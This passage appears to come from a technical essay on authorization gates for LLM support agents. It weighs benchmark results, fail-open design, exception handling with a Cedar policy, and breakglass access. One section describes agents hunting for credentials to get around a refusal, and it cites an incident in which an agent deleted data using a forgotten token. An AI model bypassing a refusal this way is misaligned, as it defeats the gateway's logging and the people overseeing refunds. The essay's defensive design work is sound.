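Reddy and colleagues credit almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. It was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate, but the drop was just two points, which is weaker evidence than they suggest. Removing the passenger gate seemed to raise the success rate, even though all nine of its refusals were correct. The increase may be chance, since they give no margins of error for these changes, but a correct refusal can also leave an agent stuck. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five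 attempts.

### Why the results differ

For a set of tasks, let *b* be the share in which the check blocks a mistake that would have spoiled the task, *r* the chance that the agent then finishes correctly, and *f* the share of otherwise successful tasks that a refusal spoils, measured against all tasks. Then:

change in success rate = *br* − *f*

In the banking test without attacks, the models made no mistakes that caused a task to fail, so *b* was zero and the gateway could only lower the score. The airline agent made many such mistakes, so gates could raise its score a lot. On the 26 tasks where a gate refused something, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

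Some rules also fitted their purpose better than others. The fare, the booking time and the insurance decide whether a customer may cancel, and all three are in the database. In one task, where the customer lied about the facts to get a cancellation, runs with the gates succeeded 16 times out of 16, while no configuration without them succeeded more than once. Checking whether a payee is new is a much less reliable way to tell whether a payment is legitimate.

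Gates could add little where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight of the benchmark's retail tasks, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent with gates. The drop may be chance, but a bug in one gate did block corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

The airline result also has limits. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks they had used to develop them. They did not test whether a firmer prompt would have worked just as well. Part of the gain may come from the explanations given with the refusals.

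The gates fail open, meaning they allow the action if they crash, to avoid further wrongful refusals. That is reasonable on a benchmark, but a gate that enforces a refund rule should block the refund if it crashes.

### How one failure leads to another

The shop's existing destination rule, which is similar to the list of known payees, lets the support agent send refunds only to the account that paid for the order. But the payments team had added the destination argument for customers with expired cards, and the rule now requires the agent to refuse those customers.

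Suppose 6 per cent of the shop's 1,240 weekly refunds involve an expired card. Staff have to handle about 74 refunds by hand. At ten minutes each, this takes more than 12 hours a week. To save time, someone may log the agent's browser in to the staff refund page.

That login gives direct access to the backend, so refunds made through it leave no entry in the gateway's log. The number of refusals falls and the rule appears to be working, so nobody corrects it or removes the login. If staff ask for exceptions instead, each one adds a rule that may later contradict another. Outdated and contradictory rules can therefore lead to direct access, which hides the faults in the rules.

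This cycle is an inference, and the evidence covers only parts of it. The credit company's superseded identity check shows that an outdated rule can be too strict without anyone noticing, and the baggage gate shows that a rule can be wrong nearly every time it applies. The PocketOS deletion shows how much damage a forgotten credential can do, but nobody had created that token to get around a refusal. It is plausible that people with a queue of angry customers would set up a spare login after a wrongful refusal, but none of these cases documents it.

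An agent might also take that step without help from staff, much as the PocketOS agent, by Crane's account, went looking for a token. An agent that can reach other credentials may respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it, so the shop should close direct routes before it makes its rules stricter.

The shop can notice the cycle early by having a person review a sample of each rule's refusals every week. If most of a rule's refusals are wrong, its owner should rewrite the rule. The shop should count refusals during outages separately, as Kubernetes does, because they don't show whether the rule is correct.

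### Granting an exception safely

Staff are less likely to look for a way around the gateway if they can get a legitimate exception quickly. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle has an expired card and wants her $80 sent to a new account. The table shows what a safe exception would contain.

| Part | In this case | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Order 1182, one named account, at most $80 | Payments to other accounts |
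| Named approver | A finance manager who did not make the request | Staff approving their own exceptions |
| Automatic expiry | First use or 17:00 today, whichever comes first | A temporary permission that becomes permanent |
| Record | The reason, the approver and the number of the gateway's decision | A refund that later looks like a bypass |
| Later review | Finance reads the week's exceptions every Monday | A faulty rule that survives on exceptions |

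Under deny-overrides, a new permission cannot defeat the destination rule, so the exception has to go inside the rule:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
unless {
  context has destination_account &&
  (context.destination_account == resource.original_account ||
   (context has exception &&
    context.exception.order == resource &&
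    context.exception.account == context.destination_account &&
    context.amount <= context.exception.max_amount &&
    context.now < context.exception.expires))
};
```

The shop writes this rule once. Each exception is then a record in a data store that the agent cannot edit. The gateway reads the record and adds it to the context. The exception lifts only the limit on destinations, so the $200 limit and the ban on refunds during a chargeback still apply.

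Cedar does not store earlier requests, so the gateway has to mark the record as used before it sends the payment. If the payment then times out, a person should find out whether it went through before anyone approves a second exception.

This kind of exception does not work while the decision point is down, because nothing can evaluate the rule. Kubernetes gives an example of a "breakglass" condition for such emergencies, in which the API server skips the webhook for users with a special permission. These users can then make changes even if the webhook has crashed. The example sets no expiry and lifts the check for every change the webhook covers, so a company would have to add limits on time and scope itself.

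The shop's simplest emergency procedure is to let a few named employees pay urgent refunds on the staff page. They should use accounts that the agent cannot access and that expire after an hour. Once the check is working again, finance can compare the payments log with the employees' notes and investigate any refund that nobody recorded.

The Monday review also shows when an exception should become part of the policy. If finance approves 74 refunds to new accounts every week, the approvers will soon stop reading the requests. The shop could instead have the payments provider confirm that a new account belongs to the same customer, and change the rule to allow refunds to confirmed accounts.
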